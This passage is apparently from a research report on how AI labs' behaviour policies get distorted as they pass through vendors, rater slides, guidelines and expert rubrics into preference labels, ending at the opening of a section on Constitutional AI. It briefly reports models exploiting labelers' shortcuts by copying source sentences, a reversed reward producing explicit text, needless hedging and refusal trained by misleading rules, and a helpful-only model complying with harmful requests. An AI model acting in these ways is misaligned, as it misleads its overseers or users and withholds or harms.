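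If human reviewers got 10 of every 100 such decisions wrong, 13 percent fewer mistakes would leave 8.7 wrong. Meta's figure is an average, so results could be worse in Burmese or Palestinian Arabic. Meta also did not say whether it judged mistakes by its public standards or its internal guidance. An AI reviewer can read every page of the guidance for every post, but it would also have followed the old slide on Ma Ba Tha.

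### How far the comparison with AI training reaches

Moderators, much like raters, work quickly and follow guidance that someone has derived from a policy. Facebook's experience suggests that a lab should check its own data team's documents, as well as its vendors' slides, for places where the policy's intent was lost.

The biggest difference is that users can see when a post has been removed, and they can appeal. If the Oversight Board takes the case, its decision on the post binds Meta, which must also respond publicly to any recommendations. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* gives the company 60 days to respond but lets it refuse, as it did over translation. A parent who gets an unhelpful answer about ibuprofen cannot find out that raters marked down a better one two years earlier, and no outside board can order the lab to change the raters' labels.

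Training also pools labels, so error rates from moderation do not carry over directly. A wrongful removal harms somebody even if the moderator's next thousand decisions are correct, whereas one bad preference label among thousands hardly matters. If a random 10 percent of labels are wrong, the reward model described earlier still scores the right answer about 2.2 points higher. But if those errors all concern one subject, such as doses printed on a packet, the model will learn the opposite of the policy on that subject.

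Labs have some advantages over social media platforms. A platform may have to change a moderation rule within hours of a shooting, while a lab can usually hold back a batch of labels, check it and have raters redo it. The lab can also test the trained model against the policy before releasing it. But raters must often judge qualities such as warmth, while moderators mostly decide whether a post falls into a forbidden category.

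The Burmese post is a rare case in which an outsider corrected a training label. Facebook had picked a copy of the post at random and sent it to a reviewer who was labeling examples to train a classifier. The reviewer marked it as a violation. Facebook deleted the copy, and an automated account then found the original and sent it to two more reviewers, who had it removed. When the Board overturned the decision, it also required Facebook to mark the post as acceptable if the company had used it in training. The Board learned of the label only because it had led to a deletion that the writer could see and appeal.

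## Experiments that change the wording, length or language of instructions

Facebook changed its rules, software and staff at the same time, so its history cannot show how much each contributed to moderators' mistakes. Researchers can isolate the effect of instructions by giving similar people different versions for the same task and comparing the results. Most of these experiments test a single step, such as adding examples to a guide or shortening it, and few involve a commercial vendor.

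### What workers copy from examples

In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues examined the instructions behind 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers wrote the questions after reading a short description of the task and, on average, about eight examples. The most common wording pattern in each dataset's examples appeared, on average, in 72.7 percent of those examples and 60.5 percent of the questions workers wrote. In one set of instructions, for questions about how long events last, all three examples used the words "how long". So did 87.6 percent of the test questions, although "for how much time" would have tested the same ability.

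To test whether "How long" is simply the natural way to ask, the researchers had ten graduate students write questions from instructions with and without examples. The phrase appeared in 68 percent of questions written with examples and 38 percent of those written without. On a second task, examples raised the share of questions asking "What is the name" from 8 to 32 percent. With only ten students, the effect sizes are rough, but examples made the phrases more common on both tasks.

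Parmar and colleagues also trained models on seven of the datasets, using only questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models scored 55.9 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. The larger models scored 54.5 and 50.0. When the training data included both kinds of question, the smaller models' gap shrank from 13.7 points to 4. These models are tiny by current standards, so the effect on a modern chatbot may be weaker.

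The result matters most for workers who write prompts and rubrics. Suppose a vendor illustrates the rule against medical advice with three questions about drug doses. Workers would probably write mostly about doses, and the lab would get little material on diets or symptoms, even though everyone had received the rule unchanged. Adding examples may not solve this. In five datasets whose instructions had relatively many examples, the pattern was even more common in the workers' writing than in the examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a varied pool of examples.

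Examples are more clearly helpful when workers label existing material. For *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), 156 annotators at four companies and 708 Mechanical Turk workers outlined surgical instruments in video frames. Each worker got a brief text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone made almost no difference. Adding pictures cut severe errors, where the outline missed the instrument completely, by a median of 33.9 percent across the five providers, mostly on difficult images. The pictures may not account for all of the improvement, because the illustrated version had 961 words and the longer text had 446, according to the follow-up study *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024).

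### Short and full instructions

A company can ask workers to give their own opinions or to apply its standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. A lab that wants raters to follow its behavior policy needs the prescriptive one. To compare the two approaches, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

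| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

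Chance alone would have produced about 68 percent agreement in the group with the short definition, so the 72.5 percent is barely an improvement. Asking people to apply criteria made a difference only when they also received the detailed guidelines. A vendor that cuts a policy down to a definition and adds "follow the client's standard" may therefore be collecting its workers' own opinions. The experiment measured only consistency, not whether people read the guidelines as the researchers meant them.

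In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) varied the length of definitions separately from their meaning. They asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. For each kind, the researchers wrote three definitions with different targets, each in a short and a long version. The long versions added explanation and examples without changing the target.

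Changing the target of the definition moved the ratings for all four kinds of bias. The effect was largest for "linguistic bias", which people rated 3.77 on average when their definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. The effects on political and context bias were only about 0.2 points. Length made a detectable difference only for linguistic bias, where the long versions raised ratings from 3.24 to 3.50. Four language models did the same task, and changing the target moved their linguistic bias ratings by 1.1 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for people.

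The two experiments are compatible because detailed guidelines can settle cases that a definition leaves open, and Wessel and colleagues deliberately left edge cases out of their long versions. A project manager can probably cut repetition safely, but cutting a ruling on a hard case changes what workers measure. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models that had to decide which part of a clinical guideline applied to a patient. They matched the reference answer in 38.3 percent of cases, and in 59.5 percent once the prompt included the guideline's entry rules. Asking for more reasoning or adding worked examples did not consistently improve on the higher figure.

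Comparing guidelines across unrelated projects can be misleading. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) covers six tasks that workers from an annotation company carried out. The task with the longest guidelines, at 27,529 characters, had the lowest agreement. But its items were also by far the longest, at 2,700 characters on average, so the length of the guidelines may not have contributed to the low agreement.

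### How freelancers read a client's rules

Workers can misread a rule even when they see the client's own words. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, collected clients' policies on how much AI their freelancers may use and showed them to 100 other freelancers. Each freelancer read one policy from each of five levels and judged how much AI use it allowed. The table gives the gap between their reading and the client's intention as Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations.

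| What the client allowed | How freelancers read it | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Too loosely | 0.38 |
| AI for minor tasks | Too loosely | 0.74 |
| AI for major tasks | No significant gap | −0.13 |
| As much AI as possible | Too strictly | −0.48 |
| Full automation | Too strictly | −1.36 |

Some of this pattern would appear even if the freelancers had guessed at random. Nobody can read a total ban too strictly or permission for full automation too loosely, so random mistakes about an absolute rule all shift the average in one direction. The same would happen with a lab's rule that a chatbot must never calculate a dose, since raters who misunderstood it could only read it too loosely.

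Some of the misreading also came from wording. Clients always counted generating ideas as a major task, while many freelancers thought early brainstorming was minor. Some policies that supposedly banned AI still allowed it for drafting, and others asked people to use "common sense". Freelancers who had worked under an explicit AI policy read the new ones more accurately.

These results apply only partly to labeling. They show that workers can misread a rule even without an intermediary, and that words such as "minor" and "sensitive" are risky because the worker has to guess where the client draws the line. The gaps are probably a different size in labeling, though. Freelancers benefit from a loose reading because AI saves them time, whereas a rater gains little from deciding that a chatbot may quote a packet. But self-interest can't explain why freelancers read the permissive policies too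 strictly. Labeling projects also often include training and a test, which might catch some misreadings before the work begins.

### Reasons and translations

In the fieldwork, clients' rules often reached workers without the reasons behind them. An experiment could test the effect of this by giving two groups of labelers the same rules and explaining the reasons to only one group, but no such experiment has turned up. The nearest evidence is from model training. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), models trained with explanations did better on unfamiliar tasks than models trained on labels alone. Reasons might similarly help people with unfamiliar cases, but this is weak evidence about labeling instructions because explaining why an answer is correct is different from explaining why a rule exists.

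We found no experiment that gave human labelers the same instructions in the original language and in translation. Researchers have more often translated the material that people or models judge. For *PolyGuard* (2025), bilingual annotators judged the safety of texts in English and in a second language, with 50 items per language. For Arabic, the majority labels on the English and Arabic versions agreed almost perfectly (0.96), although individual annotators often disagreed with one another.

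*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge, with less reassuring results. GPT-4o labeled chatbot responses in Igbo and Swahili, then English translations of the same responses. Where the labels changed significantly, they shifted toward "harmful". A second AI judge labeled fewer responses harmful in every language, so it is unclear which labels were more accurate.

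A category can also fail to match how people use a language. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), native speakers corrected labels that a lead annotator had first assigned to English translations. Both German annotators rejected the label "praise" for *praxisnah*, although the lead annotator had counted its English equivalent, "practical", as praise. When the researchers used a model as the labeler, English instructions with example phrases in the local language worked slightly better than prompts entirely in one language, by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company like Meta, which worries that translated guidance will fall behind the original, could cheaply test whether adding local examples to an English text helps human moderators.

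### Repeated retelling

In the retelling experiments that Bartlett introduced in 1932 and Williamson later relied on, each person works only from the previous person's version. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, replaced the people with language models. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran every combination five times, for 1,800 chains of 50 steps each.

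The researchers tracked each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. To find out whether different texts drifted toward the same end point, they fitted a line to each measure:

final value = *I* + *s* × starting value.

If *s* is less than 1, repeated chains move toward an end point of *I*/(1 − *s*), and 1 − *s* is the strength of the pull. For example, with an invented end point of 500 characters and a strength of 0.4, a text of 1,000 characters would finish one chain at 800, and one of 300 would finish at 380.

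The pull was weakest when models rephrased and strongest when they continued the text. A project manager should therefore cause less drift by asking a chatbot to reword a policy than by asking it to write a training course inspired by the policy. The pull on toxicity was the strongest, toward almost zero, so repeated rewriting by models could soften the offensive examples that a manual on hate speech needs. GPT-3.5 also tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

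None of the four measures shows whether a rule survived. For example, the rule "Do not give doses unless the user quotes the packet" could lose everything after "doses" with little change in tone or difficulty. The models are also old, and 50 steps is many more than a labeling project would involve.

*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tested how well a claim's stated certainty survived when two models condensed text for storage. Explicit labels helped with both models, but extra length did not help with either. A heading such as "Exception" might similarly protect an exception in a policy, but the test did not involve rules.

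### Random disagreement and a shared shift

In Wessel and colleagues' data, two people with the same definition typically differed by 1.36 points on the same article, which is more than the largest shift between definitions. This disagreement therefore affects a single rating more than the definition does. If hundreds of people rate an article, their disagreements mostly cancel out in the average, but the shift from the definition remains.

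*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this argument to reward models. More labels dilute the effect of raters' states if those states vary independently around a stable preference. But if the states persistently push judgments in one direction, averaging does not remove the bias, and it can enter the reward model even when the raters work independently. The paper is about stress and presents no data, but a misleading slide that every rater has read would have the same mathematical effect.

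Suppose a lab wants raters to prefer an answer that quotes the dose on a medicine packet over one that refuses. One group of raters knows this but works in a hurry, while another works carefully from a slide that says "no medical content".

| Measure | Hurried raters, right rule | Careful raters, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the packet answer | 70% | 10% |
| Agreement between two raters | 58% | 82% |
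| Reward gap in favor of the packet answer | 0.8 | −2.2 |
| Margin of error with 100 labels | 9 points | 6 points |
| Margin of error with 10,000 labels | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

The hurried raters weaken the reward, but the chatbot still learns the right preference, and the lab can buy more labels to be surer of it. More labels from the careful group would only make the lab surer of the wrong preference. A lab that compared the groups by agreement would choose the careful one. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, that group's labels are reliable, because repeating the work would give the same result, but not valid, because they do not measure what the lab wanted.

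Munir and colleagues argue that disagreement between annotators often reflects real ambiguity or differences in people's experience, which majority voting erases. A lab that wants one standard applied can still use disagreement as a warning that something is wrong with the guidelines or the way annotators apply them, as Röttger and colleagues note. But disagreement doesn't reveal a shift that all annotators share, and they may not notice it themselves. Wessel and colleagues' participants found all 24 definitions about equally clear, and those who felt more confident gave more extreme ratings without agreeing more closely.

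### Has anyone tested a whole chain?

No study found for this report sent a lab's real behavior policy through a whole vendor chain and compared the labels with what the policy's writers wanted. *Quality Assured* comes closest. Rädsch and colleagues sent their surgical instructions to four annotation companies through a software firm that regularly handles such projects, which made the companies less likely to recognize an experiment. Each company chose its own annotators and had its own reviewers correct their work. The researchers obtained the labels from before and after this review.

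With the more detailed instructions, review left median quality unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2 percent at the other two. Better instructions improved quality far more than review did. Reviewers improved the annotations on some difficult images, such as those with dark or overlapping instruments, so a client might get more from paying them to check only those.

The experiment tested review more than the passing on of instructions. Annotators and reviewers all worked from the researchers' original slides, not a project manager's rewrite. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also refused to answer the companies' questions about the slides, which removed one of the main ways a real vendor can fill gaps in instructions. Surgical instruments, like the road images in the fieldwork, are also easier to judge than a chatbot's tone.

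The single-step experiments show that removing criteria, changing what a definition targets and choosing narrow examples can all alter workers' output. But they measured kappa values, points on a rating scale and counts of severe errors, not the share of a policy's distinctions that survives a hand-off. The results therefore don't establish whether a typical hand-off keeps 80 or 98 percent of those distinctions, or how much of a policy survives a chain. The gap between those two percentages made a large difference in the earlier calculation.

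Multiplying the effects of separate steps would not reliably give the effect of the whole chain either, because the steps may interact. A good trainer could make up for a short guide, and a reviewer could spread a mistake in the guide. Even when the steps are identical, the result of the first may not predict later results. In one of Perez and colleagues' comparisons, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one rewrite, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine.

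A lab could run the missing test on an ordinary project. Its policy team would label a few hundred items without seeing anyone else's answers. Three groups of raters would then label the same items, one using the full policy, one using the vendor's instructions, and one with no instructions. The third group's labels would show how much of the policy raters already follow through common sense. If the second group matched the policy team less often than the first, the vendor's changes would have lowered agreement more than any added clarity raised it.

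## Direct contact, in-house raters and domain experts

If policy intent gets lost in hand-offs, fewer hand-offs should bring raters' labels closer to the ones the policy's writers would have chosen. Nobody has published a test of this for a commercial behavior policy. But several research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote their own labeling instructions, labeled some items themselves, and reported how often their workers' labels agreed with their own.

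### Two summarization projects at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used labelers supplied by Scale AI, who read a news article or Reddit post and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers sent Scale a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. Scale then taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers. When several of them agreed on an item, Scale mixed it into the freelancers' work as a test question, to find and remove weak freelancers. Most of the labels used to check the freelancers therefore came from Scale's trusted labelers, although Scale sometimes also used a few of the researchers' own.

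The resulting model copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. The researchers wanted better summaries and described a "mismatch" between their idea of quality and what labelers evaluated. They suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. But the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, an omission that was already there before the text reached Scale.

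Many of the same researchers tried again a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New labelers took a paid course in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the project, labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours, and occasionally discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call.

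The researchers now trained and corrected the labelers directly, but the contracts were no simpler than before. The labelers came from the freelance site Upwork and from two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

The table compares agreement on summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so guessing would have produced 25 percent agreement in the first project and 50 percent in the second. The last two columns correct for chance agreement with the kappa formula given earlier.

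| Who is compared | 2019 | 2020 | 2019, corrected | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 77% | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 72% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. Agreement between researchers and labelers roughly tripled. The main text of the 2019 paper gives researcher-labeler agreement as 46 percent, which conflicts with the more detailed table in its appendix. Using 46 percent would raise the first corrected value to 0.28, and the improvement would still be large.

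The 77 percent comes from summaries by a single model. Across all the training data, Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73 percent, or 0.46 after correction. The difference between the labelers' 77 percent and the researchers' 73 percent also doesn't show that the labelers understood the task better, because the researchers' figure has a standard error of four points.

Direct contact was only one of the changes. In 2019 labels were fed into training almost continuously, so the model could already have learned from a careless worker by the time Scale noticed the problem. In 2020 the researchers collected labels in large batches. They also wrote fuller instructions, which told labelers to put the essence of the post ahead of style, and had labelers write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post. They used larger models and set tighter limits on summary length.

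Selection alone can also raise agreement. Suppose half of the applicants agree with the researchers 80 percent of the time and the other half 66 percent, for an average of 73 percent. Hiring only the first half raises the average to 80 percent without any rater learning anything.

One result suggests that the labelers' standard changed. In 2019 they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human summary 97 percent of the time. In 2020 simple copying did poorly with labelers on Reddit posts, although the new length limits may have contributed. On news articles, the 2020 labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the human summary. This time the researchers checked for themselves and generally agreed. Some of the "mismatch" of 2019 may therefore have been sound judgment by labelers that the researchers did not yet share.

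An accident in the first project shows another use of contact. Labelers followed instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. A programming error then reversed the reward, and the model learned to write only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished, but the labelers would have seen the problem hours earlier. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers pull to stop the production line.

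### Later projects at OpenAI and DeepMind

OpenAI found InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors through Upwork and Scale and kept the team small so that researchers could communicate easily with each person. It screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with researchers. Ouyang and colleagues compared these labelers with a second group from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test. The screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and the unscreened ones 77.3 percent.

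OpenAI selected people partly for their sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, and such people may notice more reasons to disagree. Their disagreement therefore does not mean that screening made the labels worse.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models had learned the habits of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of labelers in the held-out group 69.6 percent of the time. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the whole team. This could still include a shared misunderstanding, since all five groups had worked from the same instructions and with the same researchers.

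OpenAI also stopped asking labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", as it had early in the project, because they had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group.

Most of the labels for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, came through a vendor. According to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), 46 contractors from Surge AI supplied about three-quarters of the data and ten from Upwork supplied the rest. The researchers wrote a detailed manual, recorded a video, and checked applicants' work by hand during a paid trial. They also completed the same set of about 100 comparisons that they required of every labeler. They agreed with labelers 74 percent of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. These rates are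 similar to those in the second summarization project, although WebGPT counted ties differently. Little policy intent may be lost when a vendor recruits the labelers but the client writes the instructions and checks the work.

DeepMind screened raters for GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations, by testing whether they agreed with its researchers. For *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) recruited contractors on a public platform and admitted those who matched the researchers' preferences on 85 percent of a set of test items. All the training data came from these "super raters".

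For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues adapted the rules to the raters who would apply them. Raters saw one rule at a time, so the researchers made each rule short and understandable without the others, and they included some exceptions in the text. The rule against financial advice, for example, allows general questions about investment. An in-house legal expert advised on the rules about medical, legal and financial advice. Raters completed an interactive tutorial and answered comprehension questions, but they still disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Glaese and colleagues attributed this partly to missing knowledge and partly to ambiguous requirements.

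DeepMind held weekly sessions in which researchers rated data themselves. This could help with ambiguous requirements, because the researchers could change a rule as well as interpret it. Regular sessions also give a team a chance to notice when its standard is shifting. Stiennon and colleagues checked for such shifts by including the same kind of comparison in most batches, and found that labelers' preferences stayed about constant.

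### Projects that keep a vendor in between

When an intermediary handles feedback, researchers can't be sure what reaches each worker. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed two groups who wrote conversations for testing chatbots that answer from documents. Seven internal annotators could ask the researchers questions and get an immediate, personal reply. Forty external annotators worked for an annotation company, whose intermediary met the researchers every week, received feedback in batches and decided how to pass it on.

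The two groups did the same task for about a year, which makes this the closest thing available to a comparison of short and long chains. But the groups also differed in size and pay, so any difference in their work could be due to those factors as well as the intermediary.

Nvidia used vendors on a much larger scale for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public collection of more than 40,000 preference comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote the guidelines, while Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and programming questions and a company called Translated managed those for questions in 13 other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, too many for a research team to hold office hours with.

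Scale's annotators usually called one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often called it slightly better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual questions, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, so the answers were closer in quality. But the programming questions came from the same collection, and Scale's annotators gave strong judgments on those too. That weakens the second explanation, though a broken program may be easier to reject than a clumsy sentence. If the first explanation is right, the two vendors taught different meanings of "slightly better", even though their guidelines came from the same author.

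The dataset's agreement score would not reveal this. Nvidia reports a very high weighted kappa of 0.89, but calculated it after removing outliers. Three to five people judged each item, and Nvidia kept the three closest answers, then dropped the item if even those were far apart. This is a reasonable way to clean training data, but it automatically raises agreement. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always match. HelpSteer3's six-point scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

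Researchers can also consult annotators before they write the criteria. For *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) held several rounds of discussion with their annotation team about conversations that mix text and pictures before choosing nine qualities to rate, such as whether the style stays consistent. Crowdworkers did the rating, and professional reviewers checked that they had followed the guidelines. The discussions could expose a criterion that nobody can apply. They would help less if a crowdworker later misread a workable criterion, when the reviewers are the ones answering questions.

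The vendor's own checks may also be designed to catch inattention rather than misunderstanding of the policy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose researchers worked closely with a vendor on training and attention tests. A group could start the main work only after it passed 85 percent of the tests, and the project removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks. Annotators had to explain 28 percent of their choices in writing, and auditors looked for copied text and signs of AI use. These checks will catch people who are not reading, but a careful person who applies the wrong rule would pass an attention test. A written explanation might reveal the mistake.

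The best documented route from a policy to labels is in *AIMS.AU* (Bora, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025). Australian law requires large companies to report what they do about modern slavery, and the researchers wanted to train models to find the required information in these reports. Because the law's criteria are broad, they consulted the government department in charge and turned seven criteria into eleven questions. They tested each draft of the instructions on a small round of labeling before revising it. Then they hired an annotation company, trained its workers with 20 reports the researchers had labeled themselves, answered questions, and corrected examples directly. During the first phase they also inspected ten finished reports every week.

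Agreement still depended on the question. The sentences marked by two annotators had an overlap of 0.94 on whether a company had consulted the businesses it controls, but only 0.53 on what the company had done to reduce risk. Bora and colleagues note that even experts interpret the law's requirements differently. Experts on the team therefore labeled a separate set of 100 reports for checking models. One person labeled half of them, and three people labeled the other half together. A lab could use a similar set to check its vendor's labels rule by rule.

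Direct correction takes a lot of time even on a small project. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, the project's leads rechecked at least 15 of every 100 items, two or three times a week. They sent each annotator corrections with a short explanation based on the guidelines. Between batches, annotators had at least one full working day to review their own labels without looking at anyone else's. This let them use the corrections to fix old mistakes as well as avoid new ones, but a vendor paid per item has little reason to offer that time.

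### Raters on the lab's own payroll

A lab can also employ raters itself. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, calls its in-house raters "AI tutors". In September 2025 it laid off about 500 of them, roughly a third of the team, according to Business Insider. Most were generalists, and xAI said it would increase the number of specialist tutors tenfold.

In-house raters can see the company's own announcements and may be one or two managers away from the people who set policy. Nobody needs to hide the client's name from them. But an employer can still write vague instructions, withhold the reasons for a rule, or let its guidance go out of date, as happened with Facebook's slides on Myanmar inside Facebook. xAI had in-house tutors but also used Scale for at least ten projects. No published figures compare how closely the tutors and Scale's workers followed xAI's instructions.

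The layoffs may have caused a loss of policy knowledge. Unlike a newly hired physicist, a tutor who has worked on many projects remembers how earlier disputes about tone or politics ended. The physicist is much better at spotting a wrong derivation, but a physics degree doesn't help decide whether an answer is warm or flattering. A lab that replaces generalists with specialists therefore has to teach its behavior policy again, to people it hired for their subject expertise.

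### Experts who write the criteria

Labs mostly want specialists because ordinary raters can't judge the answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and professional experience for programming questions. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025, directly or through vendors, although these labs had the strongest models. In their own data, the science and programming specialists agreed with one another almost exactly as often as the annotators of general questions did. Expertise may have made the labels more accurate, but agreement scores don't measure accuracy.

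OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical conversations released in 2025, is a public example of rubrics like those Mercor's experts write. More than 260 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations and assigned each criterion positive or negative points. OpenAI also had physicians grade the same answers against shared criteria, and they sometimes disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

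Disagreement over grading is easy to measure because two people have judged the same criterion. If only one expert writes the rubric for a conversation, no one may learn that another expert would have chosen different criteria. That choice can greatly affect the grade. Suppose two pediatricians write rubrics for the ibuprofen question, with the following invented points.

| Criterion | First rubric | Second rubric |
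|---|---|---|
| Calculates the correct dose for the child's weight | +5 | −5 |
| Refers the parent to the table on the packet | +2 | +5 |
| Explains when a fever needs a doctor | +3 | +3 |

An answer that explains the warning signs scores 8 on the first rubric and −2 on the second if it calculates the dose, but 5 and 8 if it uses the packet's table. The two rubrics therefore train opposite behavior. Both are medically defensible, since the first pediatrician worries about a parent who has lost the packet and the second about a chatbot that gets the weight wrong.

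Nobody showed either pediatrician the lab's medical rule, so each made their own policy rather than misreading the lab's. A model that grades with the rubric will apply that policy whenever the question comes up. Experts have good reason to trust their professional judgment, so they may be less likely than other workers to ask what the lab wants.

A lab can separate the two decisions by having its policy team write the items about what the chatbot may do and the pediatrician write those about what is medically correct. The pediatrician should still be able to object to the policy team's items, because that team may not know that parents often give too little medicine as well as too much.

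Background knowledge also matters for labeling that doesn't require professional expertise. The workers in India who labeled 58,000 Reddit comments for Google's emotion dataset were less likely than Americans to know the slang, and they did not see the surrounding discussions. The mistakes Surge AI picked out strongly suggest that many labels were wrong.

Surge's figure of 30 percent deserves less trust. Surge sells the alternative, and its own workers judged the labels. If they were wrong about one label in ten, a dataset with 25 percent bad labels would have appeared to have 30 percent (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). The check also doesn't separate the effect of slang from that of missing context, and Google could have supplied the context without changing its workers. It is weak evidence about subcontracting, since a worker employed directly by Google in the same city would have faced the same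 slang and the same missing context.

### Time, viewpoint and imitation

The main drawback of direct contact is that it takes up the time of people who know the policy. If five members of a policy team each set aside ten hours a week, they can give 40 raters 75 minutes each, or 10,000 raters 18 seconds each. A large lab therefore has to use fewer raters, train intermediaries to answer raters' questions on its behalf, or reserve direct contact for difficult rules.

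Having the policy team label a small sample, as suggested earlier, is cheaper. WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes each, so 300 of them would take 50 hours. The sample would have to include cases for each rule the team wanted to check.

A small team also brings fewer viewpoints. Of the 21 labelers who answered a survey for Stiennon and colleagues, 45 percent were American and 30 percent Filipino. Five contractors produced about half of WebGPT's data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers did not represent the people who would use the model, and that usually only one person labeled each comparison. Having few viewpoints matters less for rules with clear answers, which the lab wants everyone to apply the same way, than for rules that depend on words such as "offensive" or "respectful", where labelers with similar backgrounds may agree on a reading that people elsewhere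 would reject.

Another weakness of the figures for agreement between researchers and labelers is that researchers who correct labelers every week teach them the researchers' own tastes as well as the policy. Suppose the researchers dislike bullet points, which the policy does not mention, and 20 of every 100 comparisons are between a list and a paragraph. Labelers with no preference will match the researchers on half of those 20. Once they learn the researchers' preference, they will match on all 20, and overall agreement will rise by ten points even though they understand the policy no better. Ouyang and colleagues say they were training the model partly on their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered the labelers' questions about edge cases.

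Explaining each correction makes this less likely, since "I dislike lists" sounds like a weak reason. Discussion among the researchers also helps. In the second summarization project, two researchers agreed on as few as 65 percent of the hardest comparisons when they worked alone, and on about 95 percent of those they had discussed. A labeler corrected by one researcher before such a discussion may learn an opinion that the rest of the team doesn't share.

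Researchers in close contact with raters also pass on mistakes in their own definitions. GopherCite's raters, whom the researchers had selected for agreeing with the team, judged whether a quotation supported an answer. But a quotation can support a false statement if the source is wrong or describes a fictional world, and GopherCite did no better than before on a test of truthfulness. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had directly instructed labelers to reward humility about the model's knowledge.

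## AI systems that label from the written policy

A policy team has no time to explain its rules to 10,000 raters, but a lab can give the rules to a language model and have it produce the labels. This removes the vendor who condenses the policy into a slide and the reviewer who enforces their own version of it. The lab still has to choose which text to give the model, what to ask about it, and how to use the answers in training.

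### Constitutional AI, 2022

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaced the people who compared answers for harmfulness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complied with harmful requests. In the first stage, they asked it for something harmful, such as help getting into a neighbor's wifi network. They then gave it one instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer (the critique) and another to rewrite the answer without those faults (the revision). The model critiqued and revised its answer four times per request, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

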